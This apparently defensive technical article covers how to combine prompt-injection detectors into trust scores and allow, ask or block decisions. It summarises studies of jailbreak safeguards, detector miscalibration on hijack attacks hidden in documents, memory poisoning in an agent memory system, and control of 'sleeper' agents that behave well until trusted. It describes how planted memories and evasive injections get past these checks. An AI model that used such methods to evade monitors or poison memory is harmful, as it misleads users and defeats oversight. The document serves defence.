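Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the dependence between safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce forbidden content. They protected an older open model, Vicuna-7B, with seven safeguards of different designs, including a filter for unlikely text, two classifiers that read the model's internal state, and a separate guard model. For each safeguard, they searched for prompts that would get 100 harmful requests past it and recorded which requests succeeded.

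Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Even without a safeguard, two independent runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because Vicuna refuses some requests far more readily than others. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more often. Each safeguard also faced prompts tailored to it, so these correlations cannot be used directly in the formula for two detectors that scan the same mail.

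The team therefore also attacked the safeguards in combination. Separate tests of the six safeguards other than the guard model suggested that 47% of the requests would get past all six. When the six ran together, 57% did, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. None of the four pairs the team tested did better than its stronger member. The full set of seven also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests. Besides independence, the predictions depended on each safeguard receiving the same input as it did when tested alone. That assumption failed too, because some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's output.

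### A set of 34 detectors

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source system with 34 prompt injection detectors. Most check text against lists of patterns. The others include a trained classifier, a detector for changes in writing style within a document, and an alignment detector that compares text with known attacks and allows for synonyms.

How much the alignment detector added depended on what the other detectors already caught. On one public dataset, 26 pattern lists caught 1 of 60 attacks, and adding the alignment detector raised this to 14. On another, the lists caught 978 of 1,000 attacks, and the alignment detector caught two more. It also raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks.

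Munirathinam wrote 20 short injections to evade the style detector, and the full system blocked them all. The trained classifier flagged all 20, so the other 33 detectors caught no additional attacks. With the classifier switched off, those detectors blocked 14.

The results were weaker for paraphrased injections in long documents. Munirathinam generated 50 business documents from templates and hid an injection in 30 of them, written in the same tone as the surrounding text. With the trained classifier off, the system caught 22 of the 30 (73%) and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. It caught all 18 attempts to steal data, change the model's role or misuse tools, but only 3 of 6 attempts to override instructions and 1 of 6 attempts to extract the operator's hidden instructions. The style detector caught none of the 30, although it had helped the system achieve a perfect result on a benchmark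 that Munirathinam designed knowing how it works.

The 95% confidence interval for that 73% runs from about 56% to 86%, and the figure might be higher with the classifier on. But larger tests of the pattern lists alone support the same conclusion. On three outside benchmarks, the lists caught about 99% of attempts to steal data, 92% of explicit overrides and 37% of subtler injections. Adding more pattern lists of the same kind would do little to raise that last figure. Munirathinam notes from earlier evaluations of published defences that attackers who adapt to a detector can often defeat it.

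### Correcting for dependence

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the detectors jointly, by running all of them on held-out mail and treating each pattern of flags as a single output. If A and D both flag 720 of 1,000 attacks and 262 of 10,000 harmless mails, the likelihood ratio of a double flag is 72% / 2.62%, or about 27. The firm doesn't need to assume the detectors are independent or know why they overlap. But the number of patterns doubles with each added detector, so ten detectors have 1,024 patterns, and most would occur too rarely to count reliably.

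With more detectors, the firm can model the dependence using fewer numbers, as logistic regression roughly does. Another approach is to include the difficulty of each attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed fit this model to their jailbreak results:

log odds that request i gets past safeguard d = α(d) + u(i)

α(d) describes how weak the safeguard is, and u(i) describes how easily the request succeeds against any safeguard. Given u(i), the model treats the safeguards as independent. On Vicuna, u(i) alone predicted an average correlation of 0.49 for the pairs without the guard model. The observed average was 0.59, so this shared factor explained most of the dependence among those pairs.

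A simpler method is to discount the evidence by multiplying each detector's log likelihood ratio by a weight below 1. For two exact copies, the right weight is 0.5. For A and D with a correlation of 0.5, a weight of 0.6 gives nearly the right result when both raise a flag. Without joint data, the firm has to guess the weight, but even a rough discount is better than treating near-copies as independent. The firm could also group the detectors that share a base model or method and use only the strongest evidence from each group.

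Munirathinam acknowledges that the 34-detector system does not correct for overlap. Its scoring rule takes the highest confidence and adds a bonus, which double-counts correlated signals. He proposes weighting each detector by its past accuracy but has not built this. These weights would reduce the influence of unreliable detectors, but two copies of a good detector would both get a high weight, so the firm would still need to discount for overlap.

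The remaining option is to choose signals that depend less on each other. A record of the channel an email arrived through and a classifier that reads its wording are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Detectors that work differently but read the same text offer a weaker guarantee of independence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their safeguards on a shared set of 800 adversarial prompts, two with different designs had perfectly correlated misses because neither blocked anything.

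### Calibration when the attacks change

All these corrections rely on data about past attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how detectors perform on attacks unlike those in the dataset used to set their thresholds. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, one about four times the size of the other. The public dataset contained 399 harmless prompts and 263 direct injections, which are attacks that stand alone as prompts. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, then kept it fixed.

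For the changed attacks, Biswas inserted instructions into emails and tables from a benchmark called BIPIA. In 60 cases the instructions added scams or misinformation. In the other 150 they hijacked the task without any harmful wording, for example by making the model answer in code or in emoji. The likelihood ratios below follow from the error rates that Biswas reports:

| Detector | Missed, direct attacks | Missed, hijacks in documents | Likelihood ratio of a flag, direct | Likelihood ratio of a flag, hijacks |
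|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 69% | 45 | 0.8 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53% | 69% | 47 | 2.1 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 84% | 97% | 16 | 1.2 |

ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents and only 31% of the hijacks, so its flag changed from strong evidence of an attack to slight evidence against one. A combiner that still used the old ratio of 45 would turn these flags into high-confidence false alarms. The ratios for direct attacks are rough, since 1% of 399 prompts is only four. The detectors missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks they were built to catch.

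Biswas also tested a language model as a judge, with its threshold set in the same way. The judge missed 81% of the hijacks, but it still scored a hijack above a harmless document 91% of the time, so a different threshold would help. ProtectAI-v2 scored the hijack higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, and changing its threshold couldn't improve that ranking.

The usual measure of calibration did not reveal the problem. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and it was only 0.062 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on the scam and misinformation cases. But just 7% of the items in that test were attacks, so a detector that scored everything 0 would have had an error of about 0.07. Biswas therefore recommends computing the error on the attacks alone, where it was 0.907.

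The second figure, 0.907, is the average distance between the attacks' scores and 1, so Prompt-Guard-2 gave these attacks an average score of only about 0.09. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have a substantial error on this measure, because some real attacks look harmless and rightly receive low scores. For example, the invented detector that the firm tried on 480 old mails is perfectly calibrated and would have an error of 0.43.

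The attacks that the three detectors missed had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. These scores are low partly because a missed attack must score below the threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028. Still, a cascade that passes on only uncertain cases would never send these attacks to the second detector.

Biswas tested what the detectors respond to by giving them harmful and harmless-sounding instructions, both alone and inside a document. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 reacted mainly to harmful wording. For instructions on their own, it gave harmful ones an average score of 0.105 and harmless-sounding ones 0.001, and placing them in a document changed little. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Neither detector's scores rose noticeably when an instruction appeared inside material that the model was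 only supposed to read, although that placement is what makes it an indirect injection.

The hijack results come from one benchmark of very short texts, half of them no longer than 19 tokens. An order to answer in emoji may also not be a serious concern for a firm. The wider finding is harder to dismiss, because an email with false bank details, like the emoji order, contains no harmful wording.

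### Presence and success are different events

Biswas ran the injected documents through a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 41% of the attacks worked. With ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the attacks each detector missed worked about as often as those it flagged, so a flag was little help in predicting whether an attack would work.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, examined this difference directly. They work at Operant AI, a security company, and tested five methods that look for signs of injection in a model's internal state. For each of two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, they used 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs. They counted an injection as successful only if the model's answer materially followed it, which happened with 800 injections on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The table gives each method's AUC for telling injections from harmless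 inputs:

| Method and what it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield: signs that an injection is present | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-Lens: concepts related to attacks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker: attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role Confusion: outside text treated like system instructions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
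| Exposure probe: contact with an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting injections that failed, and the other three were better at detecting those that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model that clearly recognises an attack is also more likely to reject it. A blatant injection would then produce a strong sign that an injection is present but do no harm, while a subtler one might influence the answer without the model recognising it.

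The explanation is plausible but not established. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in length, wording or source, and the set included attacks that the team had deliberately strengthened. The team adapted some of the methods to fit one prompt format. But Gupta and Tembey cite similar results from another study, *BASIS* (2026), in which a detector separated injected from clean inputs perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The same detector's AUC fell to 0.71 when it had to pick out the successful attacks among the injections, while a detector trained on whether attacks succeeded reached 0.95.

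A combination rule therefore needs detectors that estimate the same event, or a formula that relates the events to each other. On Qwen, PIShield's average score was 0.59 for successful injections and 0.86 for failed ones. A high score is good evidence that an input contains an injection, but among inputs that do contain one, it is evidence that the attack will fail. If the firm trains a combiner on labels for presence, the weights will not suit a decision that depends on success. It can keep the two apart by estimating them separately:

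P(successful attack) = P(injection present) × P(success if present)

If an email has a 0.9 probability of containing an injection and 40% of such injections succeed, the probability of a successful attack is 0.36. Averaging 0.9 and 0.4 would give 0.65, which is not the probability of an injection or of a successful attack.

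## Can a good result on one signal make up for a bad one on another?

Monday's mail about the paper supplier's new bank account has harmless wording but a doubtful origin. The detector's output of 0.05 for the wording becomes 0.95 on a scale where higher means safer. Suppose the firm gives unsigned outside mail a provenance value of 0.15. The average is 0.55, so a system that accepts anything above 0.5 lets the assistant rely on the mail, although nobody has verified who sent it.

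Compensation means that a good value on one signal offsets a bad value on another. Every weighted sum allows it, and the weights determine how much of one signal is needed to offset another. *Agoran* (2025) proposes a marketplace where AI agents negotiate over mobile network services, and rates each agent with the formula T = 0.15S + 0.85C. S measures how well the agent's decisions match those of a central mediator, and C measures how coherent its messages are. An agent whose decisions never match the mediator's can still score 0.85 if its messages are fully coherent.

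Good behaviour in the past can also offset bad behaviour now. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiate repeatedly and rate each other with a weighted sum of five metrics, for which each model chooses its own weights. After each round, the model updates its trust in the other parties:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × latest rating

For example, if λ is 0.8 and a party with a trust of 0.95 earns a rating of 0.15, its trust drops only to 0.79. An attacker who behaves well for long enough can therefore do harm once and lose little trust.

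### From the average to the minimum

The power mean is a family of averages in which one number, p, controls how much compensation is possible. For values x₁ to xₙ with weights that add up to 1, it is:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the weighted arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted values is the square root of their product. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest value. Low values gain influence because a negative power turns small numbers into large ones. For instance, the reciprocal of 0.15 is 6.7, while the reciprocal of 0.95 is 1.05.

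The table applies these rules, with equal weights, to Monday's mail. The last column gives the lowest value one signal can have for the score to reach 0.5 when the other signal is a perfect 1.

| Rule | p | Score for 0.95 and 0.15 | Lowest value that can still reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | approaches 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
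| Power mean | −6 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | approaches −∞ | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The same choice comes up outside security in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 because the arithmetic mean treated the three as perfect substitutes.

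A bad signal also lowers a mean less when there are more good signals. If nine signals are perfect and one is 0.15, the arithmetic mean is 0.92, the geometric mean 0.83 and the harmonic mean 0.64, while the minimum is 0.15. So if a firm keeps adding checks that nearly every mail passes, it will also raise the scores of dangerous mails, unless it uses the minimum.

### Vetoes and caps

A designer can also prevent compensation for particular signals and allow it for the rest. With a veto, one bad value decides the result regardless of the other signals. With a cap, one signal sets the maximum score, and the others can only lower the score from there.

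SSL Labs, a public test that gives websites a letter grade for their encryption, uses both vetoes and caps. It combines scores for protocols, key exchange and ciphers, but a zero in any category acts as a veto and makes the overall score zero, as F5's *Security Sidebar* explains. A revoked certificate is also a veto and brings the grade down to F, according to Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process*. Qualys' *Announcing SSL Labs Grading Changes for 2017* (2016) introduced a cap of C for servers that still supported RC4, an outdated cipher. Such a server could not get an A or B however good the rest of its configuration was, but other faults could still lower its grade to F.

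A cap can affect most of the items that a system grades. Ristic (2014), in *SSL Labs*, announced a cap of B for servers that did not support version 1.2 of the TLS encryption protocol. Only about 20% of servers supported it at the time, so the cap would keep about 80% from getting an A.

The firm might use a veto for mails that link to a known malware site and a cap of 0.4 for unsigned mail from outside. Monday's mail would then score 0.4 despite its harmless wording. If its wording were suspicious enough to have a value of 0.1, the mail would score 0.1. A veto suits only signals with very few false alarms, because no other evidence can correct a false alarm. A cap suits provenance, since a doubtful origin limits how far the assistant should rely on a mail but doesn't show that the mail is hostile. Singh's rule of taking the lower of the provenance and content values is such a cap.

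### The Aegis study

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured the effects of compensation in Aegis, an open-source memory system for AI agents made by Karunanidhi's own company. When an agent needs information, Aegis ranks its stored memories by a weighted sum:

score = similarity weight × similarity + trust weight × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust depends only on the channel the memory came through. It is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages and tool outputs, 0.7 for internal ones such as the user's own conversations, and 1 for the system itself. The other terms cover the memory's age, its past usefulness and other details about where it came from.

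The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question among about 50 chat sessions. For each question, a language model generated a false answer and three short exchanges that stated it using the question's key words. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The 360 planted entries made up 1.2% of the stored memories. They were labeled untrusted, and the genuine conversations were labeled internal. For each question, Aegis retrieved 15 memories, and another model had to answer from these alone or reply that they did not contain the answer.

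Aegis also screens entries before storing them, using the "any" rule to combine four stages of checks. The screening refused none of the 360 false entries, although in a separate test it caught 83% of 250 indirect injections. The three stages before the final language-model classifier caught 155 of those injections, all because a check meant to find leaked passwords reacted to text that looked like credentials.

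Karunanidhi argues that a better content detector would not solve the problem, since recognising a false statement generally requires knowledge from outside the text. *SMSR* (2026) makes the related theoretical claim that a fixed filter that judges only the content of memories at retrieval cannot guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. The argument assumes that an attacker can always write fluent text that closely matches a given question.

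### How much similarity it takes to offset distrust

If screening lets the false entries in, only the ranking can keep them away from the model. Take an untrusted memory and an internal one, and assume that the other terms in their scores are equal. The untrusted memory ranks higher if:

similarity weight × similarity advantage > trust weight × trust gap

Dividing both sides by the similarity weight gives the margin that the untrusted memory has to exceed:

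similarity advantage > (trust weight × trust gap) / similarity weight

The trust scores of internal and untrusted entries differ by 0.7. Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so an untrusted entry could offset that gap with a similarity advantage of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries were worded to match the questions and had a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, which was more than enough to offset their lower trust.

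Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. This increased the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, more than the false entries' advantage. The results match the calculation:

| Memory and ranking | Accuracy | False entries among retrieved memories | Questions with a false entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, trust ignored | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
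| Poisoned, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, raised trust weight | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

With the shipped weights, the model answered 38 questions correctly instead of 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Since 20% of 15 memories is three, all three false entries still reached the model for every question. Raising the weight brought a real improvement, to 57 correct answers, but the model had answered 102 correctly with the clean memory. False entries now rarely came first, but the model still saw between one and two per question on average.

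The attacker succeeded with the shipped weights because he could raise similarity through his wording, and in a sum a higher similarity offsets a low score for the channel, which he can't change. Karunanidhi's attack was written in a single pass without testing different wordings, so an attacker who experimented could probably gain a larger similarity advantage.

### When the evidence itself is untrusted

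In these tests only the false entries were untrusted, so the trust label separated true entries from false ones perfectly. That would not happen in a real firm, where many harmless messages come from outside. Karunanidhi therefore ran two more tests, each both with trust ignored and with the raised trust weight.

In one of them, about 19% of the memories were harmless entries from untrusted channels, added to the same set of false ones, so only about one untrusted entry in 17 was false. Raising the weight still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, so the defence did not depend on the label matching the attack exactly. However, none of the harmless untrusted entries contained evidence needed to answer the questions, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats the 0.700 as an upper bound.

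The other test had no false entries, but the conversations that contained the answers came through an untrusted channel. Accuracy was 0.858 when trust was ignored, about the same as for the original clean memory, but fell to 0.042, or five questions out of 120, with the raised weight. No memory containing an answer reached the model for any question. The model said it could not answer in about 96% of its responses, so the user would at least have noticed most of the failures.

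The margin also explains this result. With the raised weight, an untrusted memory must be more than 0.544 more similar to the question than an internal one to outrank it. Since similarity cannot exceed 1, no untrusted memory can outrank an internal one whose similarity is above 0.456. If at least 15 internal memories exceed that level, internal memories fill all 15 places. This happens easily in a memory of around 250 entries, most of them about the same person.

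This penalty hurts genuine evidence more than it hurts an attacker's text, because only the attacker's text is worded to match the question. The raised weight removed all untrusted evidence in this test, but some false entries still got through in the earlier test.

Karunanidhi acknowledges that a memory where all the necessary evidence is untrusted is an extreme case. But the loss should grow in proportion to the share of questions that depend on untrusted evidence, so if that share is 10%, the agent loses about 10% of its correct answers. A firm's assistant could easily exceed 10%, because invoices, orders and delivery dates all come from outside the firm.

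Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work in such a sum, because the advantage an attacker can gain is about as large as the normal differences in similarity between memories. That conclusion goes further than the tests, which covered only two pairs of weights, one memory system and one similarity measure. A margin slightly above 0.32 might have kept these false entries out of first place and still let some untrusted evidence through, but it would have left little protection against a better-worded attack.

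### A quota for untrusted memories

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a quota that would limit how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted channels but reserve some places for them. The firm might, for example, keep two of the 15 places for untrusted memories and fill the rest with internal ones. An attacker could not gain more places by improving the wording, and untrusted evidence would never disappear.

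Karunanidhi has neither built nor tested the quota, and his results suggest a problem with it. Three false entries among 15 memories lowered accuracy to 0.300, and a quota of three would have admitted all three. A smaller quota would admit fewer, but if the reserved places go to the untrusted memories most similar to the question, text written to match the question will fill them first. Karunanidhi also points out that the quota depends on correct labels.

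### A power mean with dependencies between layers

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) limits compensation in a different setting, where a controller decides what each of several cooperating agents may do. It addresses the "sleeper" agent, which behaves well until it has gained trust and then causes harm. Such an agent can remain polite and cooperative while its factual claims become unreliable, so a controller that checked only behaviour would let it keep all its permissions.

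The controller instead rates every agent on five layers. The lowest, called epistemic, concerns whether the agent's claims are reliable. The others concern its behaviour, its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Trust in a layer depends on the agent's record in regular checks:

trust = passed checks / (passed checks + ω × failed checks)

Older checks count for less, and ω makes failures count for more than successes. With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a trust score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

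The controller then lowers a layer's trust if another layer that it depends on has done badly:

effective trust = own trust × (1 − coupling × (1 − trust in the prerequisite))

The coupling ranges from 0 for no dependence to 1 for full dependence, and a layer with several prerequisites has one such factor for each. When the coupling is above 0, good behaviour counts for less if the agent's claims are unreliable. For example, if an agent has a trust of 0.82 for its behaviour and 0.13 for its claims, a coupling of 0.5 reduces the effective trust in its behaviour to 0.82 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.13)), or about 0.46.

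A power mean combines the five effective values, with p = −6 in the team's test. Its weights change over time and favour the layers whose failures have recently caused the most harm. Nipu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can exceed the lowest value. With five equal weights, it can exceed that value by at most 31%. The limit is looser if the weakest layer has a small weight, and at a weight of 1% the result could be more than twice the lowest value.

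To close that gap, the controller grants a permission only if the combined score is high enough and every layer required for that permission passes its own threshold, so each threshold works as a veto. The controller repeats the calculation after each interaction and withdraws permissions that an agent no longer qualifies for.

The team tested the scheme by simulating one agent 400 times, without running a language model. For the first 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of its checks. Then the pass rate for its claims fell to 30%, while the rate for its behaviour stayed at 93%. On average, the controller withdrew a high-risk permission 3.1 steps after the change. A controller that used only the behaviour checks would never have withdrawn it.

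Nipu and colleagues also checked the limits on the power mean in 20,000 random cases and found no violations. Because these limits are mathematically proven, the check confirms that the calculation works as intended but adds no evidence about real agents. The long-run trust values in the simulation differed from the formula's predictions by 0.007 on average.

The quick withdrawal may have a drawback that the results do not include. Calculated from the published settings, trust in the agent's claims should have fallen only from 0.75 to about 0.68 three steps after the change. That drop could push the combined score below its threshold of 0.55 only if the score was already around 0.6 or lower while the agent was honest. Chance alone would often lower an honest agent's trust by a similar amount. The controller might therefore withdraw permissions from honest agents quite often, but the team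 does not report how often this happened or which coupling values they used.

### A fixed formula or a model's own score

The designs so far all use a fixed formula. A developer could instead give a language model the individual results and ask it for an overall score. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos (2026) compared the two approaches on 42 Java functions.

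They checked each function against 16 recommended practices for handling input safely, such as validating data on the server. Human experts marked each practice as followed, missing or not applicable, as did five language models. The team then combined the marks into a score between 0 and 1 using a weighted harmonic mean, because a plain average would let strong practices make up for missing ones. The formula gives more weight to practices linked to more real-world vulnerabilities and leaves out those that do not apply.

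With the best prompts, the scores calculated from the models' marks were clearly higher for secure code than for versions with deliberate vulnerabilities. When asked for a score directly, the models gave answers that differed from the reference scores by 0.40 to 0.60 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and varied a lot for equivalent inputs.

The comparison favours the formula, however, because the reference scores came from applying the same formula to the experts' marks, and the models had to guess the results without seeing it. The models' large errors show that they didn't reproduce the team's rule, but not that their scores were a worse guide to security. A fairer test would compare both kinds of score with an independent measure, such as the number of vulnerabilities in each function. The inconsistency is a problem in either case, since a threshold is of little use if the same input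 can get very different scores.

The formula's harmonic mean divides by the value of each practice, which is either 1 or 0, so a single missing practice leads to a division by zero. If the result is then counted as zero, every function scores either 0 or 1. However, Yarotskyi and colleagues report scores in between and do not explain how they handled the zeros.

A common solution is to replace each zero with a small number. If one practice with a weight of 5% is missing, using 0.1 in place of zero gives a score of 0.69, while using 0.01 gives 0.17. Designers of a trust score based on a harmonic mean therefore have to choose this number deliberately, because it determines how close the formula comes to a veto.

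### Where weighted sums work well

A good result on one signal should be able to make up for a bad one on another when both are evidence about the same event. In the earlier naive Bayes example, the lack of flags from detectors A and B outweighed a flag from C. The minimum rule would have ignored A and B and used only C's flag.

Weighted sums are also better for ranking. Suppose the firm holds back two mails. One has a provenance value of 0.15 and a wording value of 0.95, and the other has 0.15 and 0.20. The minimum is 0.15 for both, but the averages are 0.55 and 0.18, so an employee with time to check only a few mails could tell which one probably needs more attention.

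An occasional wrong value also affects a sum less than it affects the minimum. If three signals should each be 0.9 but one is 0.2 by mistake, the average is still 0.67, while the minimum drops to 0.2. This problem grows with the number of signals. If each of 20 signals is wrongly low for 1% of harmless mails, and the errors are independent, the minimum will be too low for 18% of those mails.

With the simplest prompt, the most accurate model in the web application study, GPT-4.1, marked about 95% of the practices correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 practices right for only 44% of the functions. If one missing practice leads to a very low score, a single wrong mark can make safe code look untrustworthy.

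NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards agency to checking every access request, describes both approaches. A criteria-based system grants access only if a request meets every condition, so failing any one of them blocks the request. A score-based system adds up weighted values and compares the total with a threshold set for the resource. NIST favours scores that also take recent behaviour into account over rules that administrators have to edit by hand, because such scores can adapt to changes faster. It expects both approaches to need a period of tuning, since badly chosen criteria or weights will block legitimate requests.

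The firm can average some signals and use others as caps. Suppose three detectors for the same threat give Monday's mail trust values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Averaging them gives 0.75, so one possible false alarm doesn't decide the result. The cap of 0.4 on unsigned outside mail then lowers the score to 0.4.

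## How does a score become a decision to allow, ask or block?

When detectors A and C flag a mail and B does not, Bayes' rule gives a 2.9% probability of attack. Whether that is too high depends on what the assistant will do with the mail. If it summarises a fraudulent mail for the owner, she may notice the fraud herself. If it pays a fraudulent invoice, the money is probably gone. The threshold for each action should therefore depend on how much damage an attack could do through it.

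### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the mail is an attack, a the cost of allowing an attack, and b the cost of blocking something harmless. Correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the mail then has an expected cost of p × a, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The software should therefore block if:

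p × a > (1 − p) × b

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > b / (a + b)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the firm can set b to 1 and estimate how many wrongly blocked mails would be as bad as one successful attack. Suppose it decides on 5 for a summary and 200 for an invoice:

| Action | a | b | Threshold | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Decision at 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
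| Summarising | 5 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.15 | 0.97 | Allow |
| Paying an invoice | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 5.8 | 0.97 | Block or ask |

As a trust score, 2.9% is 0.97, which is above the 0.833 needed for a summary but below the 0.995 needed for a payment.

One calibrated probability can therefore serve many actions if each action has its own threshold. The costs can also vary within one kind of action, since a large payment puts more money at risk than a small one. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) covers this case by giving each item its own threshold. But actions can share a probability only if they concern the same threat. The probability that an email is fraudulent doesn't measure the risk that forwarding it would reveal a customer's secrets.

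The thresholds also determine which voting rule the firm should use. With the three detectors from before, only mails that all three flag have a probability above 16.7%, while any mail that at least two flag is above 0.5%. So the firm should use the "all" rule for summaries and the two-of-three rule for invoices. The total costs for 100,000 mails, of which 100 are attacks, confirm this:

| Rule | Cost if the assistant summarises them | Cost if it pays them as invoices |
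|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 500 | 20,000 |
| All | about 300 | about 11,400 |
| Two of three | about 1,500 | about 3,900 |
| Any | about 25,500 | about 25,700 |

The "any" rule costs more than having no detectors at all, even for invoices, because it blocks so many harmless mails.

The firm doesn't need to know its costs precisely, because two-of-three remains the best rule for invoices whether an attack costs 40 times or 1,200 times as much as a false alarm. But *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that this threshold works only with calibrated probabilities, not with scores that merely rank items.

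### When to ask a person

A single threshold forces the software to either allow or block, even when neither is clearly right. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the traditional approach. The software could instead ask a person, but asking must also carry a penalty, or the software would refer every email to an employee.

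Let c be the cost of asking, and assume for now that the employee always decides correctly. The software should ask when c is lower than both p × a and (1 − p) × b, which means when p lies between:

c / a and 1 − c / b

With c = 0.2, the software asks about a summary when p is between 4% and 80%, and about an invoice when p is between 0.1% and 80%. It allows the action when p is below the range and blocks it when p is above. When p is 2.9%, the assistant may summarise the mail without asking but must ask before paying the invoice.

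Employees also make mistakes. If the employee approves a share m of the attacks, asking costs c + p × m × a. For the invoice, asking is cheaper than blocking if m is below about 13%. If the employee approves a larger share than that, perhaps because the assistant asks dozens of times a day, the software should block the payment.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

The base rate is the share of items that are attacks. When it is low, even a good detector's flags are mostly false alarms, because there are so many harmless items it could flag by mistake.

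Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors of prompt injection, three of which they trained themselves. The best of these three flagged 1.24% of ordinary harmless prompts. Even if it caught every attack, its flags would mean very different things at different base rates:

| Attacks per 10,000 items | Attacks flagged | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
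| 5,000 | 5,000 | 62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 112 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 123 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 124 | 7% |

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless items, as in the first row, but a firm's mail is probably closer to the last row. At that base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be real attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) therefore recommends measuring both error rates at many thresholds and choosing a threshold with few false alarms.

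The base rate also affects the cost-based decision, because it changes p. If one mail in 100 is an attack instead of one in 1,000, the same flags from A and C mean an attack probability of about 23%, and the assistant should not even summarise the mail. The detectors don't need retraining when the base rate changes. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives easy adjustment to new base rates and costs as a reason to use calibrated probabilities.

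False alarms also accumulate over a task, since an agent may read several tool outputs before it finishes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this for 15 detectors in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks without running a language model, which produced 339 outputs that were certain to be harmless. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of these outputs. That would have stopped 69% of the tasks, because a single flag is enough to stop a task. Another detector, PIGuard, scored the message "Password updated." as almost certainly an attack.

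ProtectAI v2 flagged only about 1% of ordinary business emails, so a test on emails would not have revealed the problem. The firm can run Liu's kind of test on its own tool outputs without any attacks. Detectors that raised many false alarms in AgentDojo also tended to raise many in τ-bench, a second simulated environment with a different data format.

How many attacks a detector catches is harder to predict. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in each test. PIGuard, which was trained partly on BIPIA data, then caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught about 74% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Horizon-Labs, which was trained partly on injections hidden in tool outputs, caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with almost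 no false alarms. These tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to a detector would probably do better.

### Ranking versus deciding

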